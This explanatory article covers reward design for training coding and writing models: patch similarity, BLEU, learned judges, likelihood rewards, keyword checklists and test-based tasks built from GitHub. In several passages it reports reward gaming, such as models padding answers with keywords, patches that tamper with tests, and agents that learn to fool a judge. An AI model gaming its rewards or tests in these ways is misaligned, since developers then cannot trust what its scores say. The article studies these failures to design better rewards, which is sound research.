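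Running the tests also takes a lot of computing power. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* describes early experiments with 16 issues per training step and 32 attempts at each. Every attempt needs its own copy of the project and about one processor core, so a step can occupy 512 cores in addition to the hardware that runs the model.

A program can measure how closely the text of a proposed change resembles the oracle patch without installing or running anything. This works in any programming language and for projects that have no tests.

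### The SWE-RL reward

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, were the first to apply this idea to real software issues on a large scale. They gathered about 11 million pull requests from GitHub's public records and selected 273,000 for training, each linked to an issue describing a bug. The prompt contained the issue and the full text of the relevant files. The model reasoned about the problem, then wrote its fix as search-and-replace edits. It had to find the faulty lines itself, in a single response and without running any code.

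The reward was

- −1, if the edits were in the wrong format
- otherwise, the similarity between the model's patch and the oracle patch, from 0 to 1

Training started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and ran for 1,600 steps of GRPO, with 32 issues per step and 16 attempts at each. The resulting model resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked GitHub issues. This was a strong result in February 2025 for a model of its size.

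However, that score depended on running tests, which similarity had replaced only during training. For each issue, the model wrote 500 candidate patches, and the software used test results to choose which one to submit. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Satori-SWE*, report that the model scored 37.0% with 80 candidates and 40.0% with 160.

*CWM* indicates how much tests can add at that stage. Meta's model resolved 53.9% of the same issues with one attempt each. Submitting its most frequent patch, matched by exact text, raised this to 58.4%. Choosing among 16 candidates by running tests raised it to 65.8%.

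Wei and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison, in which each model received the files that needed editing and made one attempt per issue, with no tests to help choose:

| Model | Edits in the right format | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, before training | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match only | 94.2% | 29.0% |
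| Reinforcement learning, similarity score | 95.6% | 34.8% |

The original model rarely wrote its edits in the required format, so the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% is a poor measure of how much its bug fixing improved. The supervised model is a better baseline because it had learned the format from example solutions. The model trained with the similarity reward solved 26 more of the 500 issues than the supervised model, a gain of 5.2 points.

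The exact-match version gave 1 for reproducing the oracle patch exactly and 0 for any other patch in the right format. Exact matches are rare. If a model produces one in every thousand attempts, about 98% of groups of 16 contain none, and the model learns only to keep to the format from those groups. The 5.8-point advantage of the similarity score therefore shows that credit for near misses is better than almost no credit. Both rewards compare text, so the experiment cannot show how either compares with a reward based on running tests.

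The training also improved results on five other kinds of task, including mathematics and general knowledge, whereas supervised fine-tuning made them worse on average. Some of the improvement was in how the model formatted its answers. On MATH, the score rose from 63.2% to 73.7% when marking was strict about format, but only from 70.9% to 73.7% when it was lenient. On a test of finding an input that makes a program produce a given output, the score rose from 60.5% to 71.6%. The supervised model reached 68.4%, so most of that gain did not need reinforcement learning.

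### What the score counts

The similarity score comes from difflib, a module in Python's standard library. It finds the longest run of characters that the two texts share, then does the same with the text on either side of that run, and so on until nothing matches. The score is

similarity = 2 × matched characters / total characters in both texts

Suppose the oracle patch consists of the line `if n <= 0:`, which has ten characters including spaces, and n is always an integer:

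| Model's line | Matched characters | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if n <= 0:` | 10 | 20/20 = 1 | Yes |
| `if n < 0:` | 9 | 18/19 ≈ 0.95 | No |
| `if n < 1:` | 8 | 16/19 ≈ 0.84 | Yes |
| `if 0 >= n:` | 7 | 14/20 = 0.70 | Yes |

The second line is wrong when n is 0, which may be the case the developers wanted to fix. It still scores higher than two correct lines because it matches the oracle except for one missing character. If a group contained only the second and third lines, GRPO would make the wrong one more likely and the right one less likely.

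Averaging over many issues may do little to correct such errors, even though developers elsewhere will have written `if n < 1:`. Suppose the two correct versions are equally common as oracles. The wrong line scores 0.95 against one and 0.89 against the other, an average of 0.918. Either correct line scores 1 against itself and 0.84 against the other, an average of 0.921, so the reward favours the correct code by only 0.003.

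Facebook Research's *SWE-RL* (2025), the code repository that accompanies the paper, scores changes instead of whole files. A whole-file score would be nearly useless, because in a file of 10,000 characters where the fix alters ten, a model that changed nothing would score about 0.999.

The repository offers three versions of the reward. The one used for the paper compares the model's search-and-replace edits with the developers' changes. Another compares unified diffs, the standard format for listing code changes, and the third works with any editing format. (Facebook Research warns that it reorganised the code before release, so details may differ from the version used in training.)

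A unified diff normally includes three unchanged lines on either side of each edit. If the comparison includes these lines, they count as matches whenever two patches edit the same place. With 200 characters of identical surrounding text, the scores of 0.84 and 0.95 in the example become 0.993 and 0.998. The gap shrinks from about 0.1 to 0.005, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would magnify it again. In a group of those two patches, the advantages are −1 and 1 with or without the surrounding text.

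The shared text is useful because it rewards a model for finding the right place to edit. A failed attempt at the right line scores well compared with an edit to the wrong function, which matches little more than stray characters. Finding the fault is a large part of fixing a bug in an unfamiliar project, and a model that cannot yet write working fixes can still learn to find it.

The score also trains the model to write what the developers would have written, including details that don't affect how the program runs. In the repository's own example, the change adds type annotations to a function, turning `lst` into `lst: list[int]` and marking the result as `list[int]` too. Python ignores these annotations when it runs the function. A model that wrote the shorter `list` in both places would score 0.87 on that line, although both versions would get the same results on an ordinary test.

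Comments can affect the score even more. If the developers added a 30-character fix and a 90-character comment, a model that writes the identical fix without the comment scores 2 × 30 / (30 + 120) = 0.4. Merged pull requests may also include cleanup unrelated to the issue, and a model that leaves it out loses reward too.

A similarity reward most underrates working fixes that differ from the known one. A developer might prevent a crash by checking a value inside a function, while the model checks it where other code calls that function. Both fixes can work, but the patches share little text because they edit different lines, perhaps in different files. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to find a simpler or more robust fix than the developers' own, and it gives such a fix a lower score.

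### More valid code, few extra fixes

Zeng, Shen and colleagues tested string matching against a learned alternative. They used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that they had already fine-tuned to write and revise patches, and told it which files to edit. In separate runs, they trained it with the string-matching reward from *SWE-RL*, with a reward model that classifies patches as correct or incorrect, and with both. The results are for the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified:

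| Training | Issues resolved | Patches with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 137 | 427 |
| + string matching | 140.7 | 478 |
| + reward model | 171 | 404 |
| + both | 179.3 | 471 |

String matching produced 51 more patches with valid syntax but resolved fewer than four additional issues. Zeng, Shen and colleagues conclude that it helped the model with syntax but did not improve its reasoning. The reward model resolved 34 more issues but produced 23 fewer patches with valid syntax. Combining the two kept most of the improvement in syntax and resolved about eight more issues than the reward model alone. The numbers of resolved issues are averages over three trials.

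It makes sense that resembling working code helps with syntax. The oracle patch always has balanced brackets and correct indentation, so patches that imitate it usually do too. But the test gave the model up to five more tries if its first patch had invalid syntax. This probably reduced both the value of getting the syntax right the first time and the apparent benefit of string matching.

The result looks less favourable than the one in *SWE-RL*, but the two experiments measure different things. Wei and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, whereas Zeng, Shen and colleagues added reinforcement learning to a model that had already been fine-tuned. The second group also had only about 29,000 training examples, compared with 273,000 in *SWE-RL*. String matching may need more data or a larger model, or it may add little once a model can write patches in the right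 form.

The reward model still needs some tests, because someone had to label patches as correct or incorrect to train it, presumably by running tests. But those patches covered only 1,889 issues, so the reward model extended a small number of test results to a much larger training set. It is also faster than running tests. Writing ten patches and choosing one took 18.1 seconds per issue with the reward model and 92.8 seconds with tests.

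Their full training method rewards a new patch with its score, R, minus the earlier patch's R, apart from a penalty for bad formatting. This is a form of potential-based shaping, which rewards progress but keeps a high R as the goal. If R is higher for `if n < 0:` than for `if n < 1:`, the trained model will be more likely to write the first.

### Tests first, similarity second

*CWM* uses both tests and similarity, but in a strict order. The agent works on an issue for up to 128 turns, and the software then runs hidden tests, which the agent normally does not see, on its final code. The reward is

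- 1, if all the hidden tests pass
- 0, if any test fails but the patch's similarity to the oracle patch is above 0.5
- −1, if any test fails and the similarity is 0.5 or lower

The order of the rewards is very different from that in *SWE-RL*:

| Patch | Reward in *SWE-RL* | Reward in *CWM* |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests, similarity 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Fails, similarity 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fails, similarity 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
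| Fails, similarity 0.2 | 0.2 | −1 |

Meta gives two main reasons for keeping similarity at all. It encourages the model to locate the bug more precisely and to produce something closer to the developers' fix, and it provides a training signal on issues that the model cannot yet solve. Suppose all eight attempts at an issue fail. With tests alone, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing. If three of the patches are above the threshold, the rewards are three zeros and five −1s, with a mean of −0.625. The three closer patches then get an advantage of 0.625 and the others −0.375, if all the attempts are equally long. (*CWM* weights the mean by length and does not divide by the standard deviation.)

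This situation was common in Meta's data. Of the 12,600 training issues, the fine-tuned model had failed 5,700 in every one of at least 32 attempts. Meta also got a signal from these issues by including the hidden test in the prompt as a hint early in training, which raised the success rate on them from zero to about 30%. It removed the hints later.

The threshold is meant to stabilize training by giving no reward to patches with low similarity. A score of 0.3 may reflect only the brackets, keywords and common variable names that any two pieces of code in the same project share. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, independently found the same problem when using a text-similarity reward based on the one in *SWE-RL* to train models to repair code. It reports that scores below 0.5 tended to give unreliable guidance. Adjusting the reward to address this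 improved the results.

There is little evidence for the hybrid reward itself. *CWM* reports that it "showed benefits in early ablation" (a comparison with and without it) but gives no figures. The model's score of 53.9% on SWE-bench Verified reflects its whole training, including three rounds in which Meta fine-tuned it on its own successful attempts. Those rounds alone raised the model's score to 43% before its final reinforcement learning.

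### Why the order limits gaming

In *CWM*, a failing patch always earns less than a passing one, however closely it resembles the oracle. The wrong line `if n < 0:` gets a reward of 0 if a hidden test checks `n = 0`, while both correct alternatives get 1. A model therefore always loses reward if it gives up a working fix to imitate the developers more closely. Simply adding a similarity bonus to the test result doesn't guarantee this.

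Similarity can raise a model's reward only from −1 to 0. Above the threshold of 0.5, copying the developers' comments or variable names earns no further reward. Once all of a model's failed patches are above 0.5, the rewards for its attempts differ only by whether they pass the tests.

Checking the tests before similarity can still discourage original approaches, because the model chooses an approach before it knows whether the tests will pass. Suppose an original approach passes 40% of the time and otherwise produces a patch with low similarity. Its average reward is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. A cautious edit that resembles the developers' fix but never works earns 0 every time, so the reward favours it. The original approach earns a higher average reward only if it passes more than half the time. If passing earned 1 and failing earned 0, it would earn more than the cautious edit at any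 success rate above zero.

This conflict may be uncommon, since finding the right lines usually helps with both similarity and the tests. Making the step smaller could reduce it. If dissimilar failures earned −0.1 instead of −1, the original approach would average 0.34 and need a success rate of only about 9% to beat the cautious edit. But the signal on unsolved issues would be ten times weaker in *CWM*, which does not rescale its advantages.

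### What developers use instead

Patch similarity seems to have largely disappeared from published training methods for coding models in 2026, although many companies do not disclose their rewards. The most recent model release clearly documented as using it is *Nemotron-Cascade*, from December 2025, where it was not the preferred option. NVIDIA got better results there by having Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter coding model, judge how well the model's patch agreed in meaning with the known fix than by comparing their text.

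*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to the end of 2025, recommends tests as the main reward for resolving issues wherever a project has them. It recommends similarity only as an auxiliary signal, much as *CWM* uses it.

Tests can also provide the partial credit that made similarity attractive. *ExecCritic* (2026) describes a coding agent that revises its repairs after seeing the results of a test whose code it cannot read. A missing or invalid patch earns 0, as does one that tampers with the tests. A valid patch earns 0.1 if it fails the selected training test, 0.2 if it passes that test but fails the full official test suite, and more if it fully succeeds. As in *CWM*, some failed attempts score higher than others, but never as high as a successful one. Unlike in *CWM*, the partial credit depends on what the code does, so `if n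 < 1:` and `if n <= 0:` always earn the same.

Partial credit from tests still requires an environment to run them in. *SWE-World* (2026) replaces the environment with a language model that predicts the test results. The model receives the agent's patch and uses the oracle patch as a reference while working through what each test would do. It returns 1 only if it predicts that all of them will pass. A model that interprets the code correctly can recognise that `if n < 1:` does the same job as the developers' line. But the model can also be wrong, and an agent might learn to write patches that the model wrongly accepts.

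Developers often evaluate such judges by how well they pick the best of several patches, but a judge that does this well may not work well as a reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) found that two judges that picked patches almost equally well could give very different results in reinforcement learning. A judge can pick the best patch just by scoring it highest, but training also uses the scores of the other patches.

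Similarity rewards remain more common in fixing security vulnerabilities, where, according to Masud and colleagues, reliable tests are often unavailable. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) aims to reward fixes that are equivalent to the human one even if the text differs. Its reward combines the overlap in wording with three comparisons of structure: how the code's parts are nested, the order in which its steps can run, and how values pass from one step to another.

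Comparing structure should help when a model renames variables or lays out the code differently. It does not help with the one-line example, where all three versions test n against a number and therefore have the same structure, order of steps and flow of values. If the comparison also includes the symbols within the structure, the wrong line, `if n < 0:`, differs from the oracle in one place and the correct line, `if n < 1:`, differs in two, so the wrong line still scores higher. Running the code with n equal to 0 would tell the two lines apart.

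## Does comparison with a reference work for long free-form text?

A request such as "explain why the 2008 financial crisis spread" has no test suite or final number to check. A good 600-word answer might make 30 claims in almost any order and wording, so two good answers may not share a single sentence. One false claim can also spoil an otherwise excellent answer.

Developers often have one good answer, from a person or a stronger model, that they can use as a reference, as with patch similarity for code. Researchers have tried scoring outputs by counting the words they share with the reference, training a small model to judge closeness, measuring how probable the reference becomes after the model's reasoning, and turning the reference into a checklist.

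### Counting shared words

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU, an old measure from machine translation, as the whole reward. With the usual equal weights, it is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. A repeated sequence counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. Padding the answer therefore lowers pₙ, and making it shorter than the reference lowers BP.

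Suppose the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work":

| Answer | BLEU | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1923 after eight years of work | 0.66 | No |
| Work took eight years and the bridge opened in 1932 | 0.47 | Yes |

BLEU scores the false sentence higher because it differs from the reference by only one word. Using several references helps because a true answer can then match more wordings, while the wrong date still matches none.

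BLEU nevertheless often agrees with people. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared, BLEU with five references picked the answer users preferred 74.2% of the time, against 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Always picking the longer answer matched their choice 65.1% of the time. The quality of the reference matters a lot. With a single reference from a very small Qwen model, agreement was 60.9%, worse than always picking the longer answer.

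Chang and colleagues then trained models on the 5,000 prompts with the lowest initial BLEU scores out of a pool of 50,000, mostly writing tasks. Using BLEU as the reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four instruction-following benchmarks, judged by a language model, from 34.3 to 44.6. The average was 45.9 with the reward model, 40.0 with supervised fine-tuning on the references and 35.3 with random rewards. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than training with either BLEU or the reward model.

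In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the BLEU-trained Qwen model scored higher than both alternatives on an automatic check of individual claims for two sets of questions, and level with the reward-model version on a third. The bridge example suggests the opposite, that training with BLEU should produce false claims. A likely reason for the high scores is that names, dates and figures appear in most good answers to a question, whereas the wording around them varies. The check does not measure whether an answer addresses the question.

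The paper also checks for gaming, since a model can easily exploit word matching. Two of its co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good as the reward-model version's in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The BLEU-trained model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", but fewer than 1% of the references contain the word, so matching them cannot explain the habit.

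### A small model that judges closeness

A trained scorer can give a paraphrase of the reference as much credit as a copy. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called PrefBERT, with only 150 million parameters. It takes the reference and the answer together as input and returns a number between 0 and 1. Its training data contained about 19,000 examples, each with an answer rated for quality from 1 to 5. Each rating s was rescaled to (s − 1) / 4, so a rating of 4 became a target of 0.75.

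They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PrefBERT and with three other rewards. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context. The third is a learned reward model that sees no reference. Ratings are out of 5:

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words |
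|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Learned reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

Training with the learned reward model made the policy's answers longer, and by step 60 they had reached the 1,024-token limit. GPT-4 rated these answers highly, but people did not. Both gave high ratings to answers from the model trained with PrefBERT. When asked to categorise machine learning, natural language processing and robotics, the models trained on ROUGE-L and BERTScore tended to define each term, while the PrefBERT model sorted the terms and explained its categories.

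Two problems make the human ratings less reliable. Four of the paper's authors gave the ratings, on only 150 prompts, and PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets that make it up, which is impossible for an average. The 0.05 gap between PrefBERT and ROUGE-L is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but these problems are unlikely to explain the learned reward model's low rating.

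PrefBERT may have rewarded presentation as well as meaning. The share of answers with structured formatting, which the annotators found easier to read, rose from 29% to 81%. A single rating covered accuracy, relevance, clarity, concision and completeness, so a fluent answer with one false claim could still score well. The results do not show whether false claims became rarer.

The poor results for fine-tuning and word overlap are probably due in part to the references. Some came from a Reddit forum where users give casual explanations, and Li, Chang and colleagues note that many may be poor or wrong. A model rewarded for similarity to a weak reference learns to write weak answers.

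### The probability of the reference

The model being trained can also do the scoring. In VeriFree, the method that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the model writes its reasoning, and the software then appends the reference answer and computes its probability:

reward = P(reference answer | question, reasoning)

If the reasoning ends with "a total of 7 apples" and the right answer is 6, the model then gives "6" a very low probability. The reward is that probability, so it is close to zero. When only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the average reward from an exact-match verifier. For example, if the model would answer "6" in 30% of attempts after the same reasoning, it gets 0.3 every time instead of 1 in some attempts and 0 in the rest, which makes the training signal less noisy. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro,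 VeriFree raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for training with a separate verifier model.

Multiplying token probabilities makes the reward very sensitive to a single unlikely token. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages them instead. In its example, a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the mean only from 0.537 to 0.550. *RLPR* then subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, so that an easily guessed answer earns little, and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

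Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 on seven benchmarks when trained this way on questions from outside mathematics. The average was 52.6 with a rule-based verifier, 52.0 with a trained verifier model and 49.4 in a rerun of VeriFree. Yu and colleagues also checked their reward against human marks on a sample of responses. On general questions, it separated right responses from wrong ones better than either kind of verifier.

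Both methods reward reasoning that makes the reference likely, but they don't score the answer that the model itself writes, so a false claim in that answer doesn't directly lower the reward. They can also under-reward good reasoning that leads to a correct answer worded differently, because the reference's exact wording may remain improbable. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) addresses this by grading how consistent the generated answer is with the reference.

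### When the reference or the reasoning is long

These successes came from short answers, and VeriFree's training data excluded references longer than seven tokens. If each token of a 200-token reference has a probability of 0.8, the whole text's probability is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Raising each token's probability to 0.81 makes the text 12 times as likely, but the reward is still practically zero. The log-probability remains usable, rising from −44.6 to −42.1.

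Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a study led by Meta, tested these variants on long answers. The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical proofs. Perplexity measures how surprising the model finds the reference, and lower is better:

| Training | Perplexity of the reference | Tokens of reasoning |
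|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average token probability, as in RLPR | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 |

The model learned nothing when the reward was the plain probability. With the other two rewards, it did only as well as with ordinary fine-tuning and stopped reasoning; the few reasoning tokens left were mostly formatting. The same happened with a Qwen model and with general instructions. On short maths answers, by contrast, the reasoning shrank at first and then recovered. There, log-probability matched or beat a right-or-wrong reward when the model gave its most likely answer.

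Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that even before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the reference, which may have started the collapse. Penalising short reasoning stopped it from collapsing but made the results worse. They have no complete explanation, and they cite earlier work in which about ten times as much training eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers. Their test also measures how well a model predicts someone else's text rather than how well it writes.

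Long reasoning causes a separate problem even when the answer is short. In *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning From Posterior Concentration*, Kao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that as reasoning grew longer, the rewards for reasoning that ended in right and wrong answers moved closer together. Rewards within a group also became more alike, which leaves GRPO with smaller differences to learn from. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between their reward and output length, so longer outputs do not earn more, but this does not show that the reward still separates good reasoning from bad. Kao and colleagues select prompts less likely to produce near-identical rewards and penalise unnecessary length. Their method beats RLPR on six of seven benchmarks, by up to 4.0 points.

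Ranking attempts against each other avoids the problem of vanishingly small probabilities. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a method for creative writing, computes the log-probability of the reference when it follows the model's reasoning and answer, then rewards each attempt by the share of the other attempts in its group that it beats. An attempt that beats 12 of the 15 others earns 0.8, however small the probabilities are. A second term rewards steps that contain a phrase such as "wait" and make the reference more likely. It counts these steps but ignores the size of the improvement, so that the model cannot gain reward from chance swings in probability. Each extra step adds less reward, to discourage padding.

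With this method, Llama 3.1 8B's average benchmark score rose from 18.5 to 41.0. However, language models graded the writing, and much of the gain may come from an earlier stage of fine-tuning on 20,000 reasoning examples. Rewarding reflection might also prevent the collapse reported in the Meta study, but the two set-ups differ too much to tell.

### A checklist taken from the reference

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, reward only the parts of a reference that matter. A language model lists the key points an answer must cover and picks out a few keywords for each, about 15% of the reference in total. It also writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, no model is needed to compute the reward, which is the average of a style score and a content score. For each key point, the content score is

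longest run of keywords in the same order, allowing gaps / larger of the two keyword counts

Suppose the keywords for one point are "1932", "eight years" and "steel". An answer that mentions all three in that order scores 1, and one that puts "eight years" first scores 2/3. An answer that goes through the list twice has six keywords, three of which match, so it scores 0.5. This rule lets a model rephrase everything except the keywords. However, an answer that contradicts the reference can also score 1, such as "it did not open in 1932, took more than eight years and contains no steel".

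They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 prompts and averaged its scores on five open-ended benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 36.3 |
| RLPR | 36.7 |
| Language-model judge with a checklist | 37.2 |
| Learned reward model | 37.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 100,000 examples | 38.5 |
| Keywords and style checks | 39.8 |

RLPR nearly tied with fine-tuning on the same number of examples, which fits the Meta result. BLEU did much worse here than in *BLEUBERI*, where it beat fine-tuning by 4.6 points on a model of the same size. *BLEUBERI* selected prompts with low initial BLEU scores and used different references and benchmarks, so BLEU's success may depend on the set-up.

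The order rule was essential. When Jiang, Wang and colleagues rewarded only the percentage of keywords present, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote extremely long answers to include as many keywords as possible. Its average score fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 it reached with no content reward.

### Is a reference harder to game than a judge?

The best evidence that comparison with a reference helps concerns length. In the PrefBERT study, the learned reward model led to 710-word answers that people disliked. The learned reward model in the keyword study also kept favouring longer responses, while answers trained with the keyword reward grew at first and then shortened. A reference gives the reward a fixed standard for length. It also gives a likelihood reward a fixed text whose probability it can measure. When Yoon and colleagues instead rewarded the probability of the model's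 own response, average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, mostly through repetition, and the quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

But a badly designed rule can still fail when it uses a reference, as the keyword-counting experiment shows. The comparison with learned judges is also confounded, because PrefBERT is itself a learned judge that takes a reference as input, and the keyword method checks length explicitly. In *BLEUBERI*, the reward model showed no comparable failure and scored slightly higher than BLEU on both Qwen models, though answers were limited to 512 tokens, which left little room for padding.

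A reward can resist padding and still miss false claims. BLEU, keywords and probability all compare an answer or its reasoning with a reference text. None of them checks facts independently, so they cannot verify a claim that the reference doesn't mention.

Recent systems often combine a reference with a judge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model, describes a learned judge that compares each response with a fixed reference and penalizes excess length. For open-ended questions, *EAPO* (2026) sums a neural measure of relevance to the reference, a language model's judgment of the reasoning, and ROUGE-L. Full research reports often have no good reference. For these, *Step 3.5 Flash* uses a judge with a list of criteria, while *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a judge compare a model's reports with each other over several rounds. On a benchmark of such reports,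 *Tournament-GRPO* scored 4.52 points higher than the best alternative reward tested.

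## How are long software tasks rewarded when tests can be run?

To reward a code change by running it, developers need a working copy of each project and tests that distinguish a real fix from a failed one. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to build such tasks from GitHub. The method was intended for a benchmark, but developers now use it to produce training tasks.

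### From pull request to training task

SWE-bench began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Jimenez and colleagues kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after applying the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Universe*, automated the process for Alibaba's Qwen models in four steps:

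1. A language model splits the merged change into a fix patch, which changes the program, and a test patch, which changes its tests.
2. The software restores the project to its state before the fix and adds the test patch.
3. An agent builds a container, an isolated environment with the software the project depends on, and writes a script that runs the tests and reports a pass or a fail.
4. The software runs the script with the test patch alone, when it must fail, and again with the fix patch added, when it must pass.

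Suppose the fix changes `if n < 0:` to `if n <= 0:`, and the test patch adds a test with n = 0. If the script passes on the old code, it does not detect the bug. If it fails on the fixed code, the container may be broken, or the test may check for something the fix does not provide. *MEnvAgent* (2026), which describes another system for building such environments, also requires the script to fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code.

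The building agent can switch between the broken and fixed versions, see why its script failed and try again. On a held-out set of pull requests, this raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%. But a script can give the right result for both versions without running the project, for example by searching the file for the text `if n <= 0:`. Such a script would reject the equally correct `if n < 1:`. A language model therefore inspects each script and rejects those that only match text. On 320 pull requests in many programming languages, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the two versions in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% counted as valid after excluding the scripts that only matched text.

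Chen and colleagues started with 33.3 million pull requests and filtered them to about a million candidates, which yielded 717,122 working tasks. They added 90,571 more tasks from pull requests with no linked issue, using each pull request's title and description as the instruction. The total of 807,693 is about 64 times the number of issues Meta used for *CWM*.

Even the developers' own fix does not always pass its tests. *SWT-Bench* (2024) found that for 311 of the 2,294 SWE-bench tasks, the fix could not run without errors or did not pass reliably. Some tests failed at random, some test set-ups were faulty, and some slow tests ran out of time. Training on such a task would sometimes penalize a correct solution, so one successful run of the known fix does not show that the task's tests are reliable.

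### All tests or nothing

The tests for a task fall into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, which shows the agent solved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, which shows the agent did not break anything else. In SWE-bench, 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, while the median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests.

The usual reward is 1 if every test in both groups passes and 0 otherwise, so an agent cannot make up for a broken feature by fixing something else. Chen and colleagues used this rule to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with up to 200 turns per attempt. Its score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, rose from about 32% to 42.0%.

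An all-or-nothing reward gives a patch that passes 51 of 52 tests the same score as an empty one. If every attempt in a group of attempts at the same task fails, the model learns nothing from that group, so *CWM* falls back on similarity to the known fix. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with eight attempts per issue and found that the all-or-nothing reward gave a learning signal in only 47.9% of groups on average.

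### When the tests do not match the instruction

The two-part check shows that the tests detect the developers' fix, but not that someone reading the issue could work out what the tests require. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team gives examples of instructions only a few words long and instructions that refer to private Slack discussions. Some tests check behaviour unrelated to the request, and others require the program's output to contain the developers' typing error, so an agent that spells the word correctly fails.

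Qwen built a judge agent to find such tasks. It explores the container, runs commands and reads the tests, then decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The table compares three versions with human labels, each using a majority vote of three runs:

| What the judge receives | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
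| Task, container and tests | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| + labelled examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| + labelled examples and the known fix | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Going by the labels, precision is the share of judge-approved tasks that people also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved tasks that the judge also approved. Clarity is easier to judge than matching, because matching requires the judge to work out from the source code what the tests check. Showing the judge the known fix helped it recognise more of the good tasks, but about a quarter of those it approved still had tests that did not match. The recall figures are consistent with a benchmark of only 47 matching tasks, where one task changes recall by two points, so the differences between versions are uncertain.

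Qwen then trained a model with and without the filter. Filtering improved scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger code changes, but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. Qwen reports these results as training curves and does not state the size of the gains.

### Tasks that no attempt solves

A task that a model never solves may be hard or impossible. Qwen sorted the tasks in SWE-rebench, a public collection, by how often a model solved them. The never-solved group contained a much larger share of defective tasks than the others, while nearly all of the frequently solved tasks were sound. Dropping every unsolved task would remove many defective tasks, but also the sound ones that are just beyond the model's ability.

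For *CWM*, Meta kept such tasks and temporarily made them easier by putting the hidden test in the prompt. At the resulting success rate of about 30%, a group of eight attempts has a 94% chance of containing both successes and failures, so most groups provide a training signal. Meta sampled these tasks less often at first. It does not report how often the model solved them after the hints were removed, or how a run without hints would have compared.

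Qwen's finding suggests that some of the 30% may come from repairing defective tasks. If a test requires a misspelled message, an agent that can read the test can copy the spelling, but the task becomes impossible again once the hint is gone. Meta removed tasks whose tests could not pass, but it does not describe checking whether the instructions matched the tests.

### Runs of a hundred turns or more

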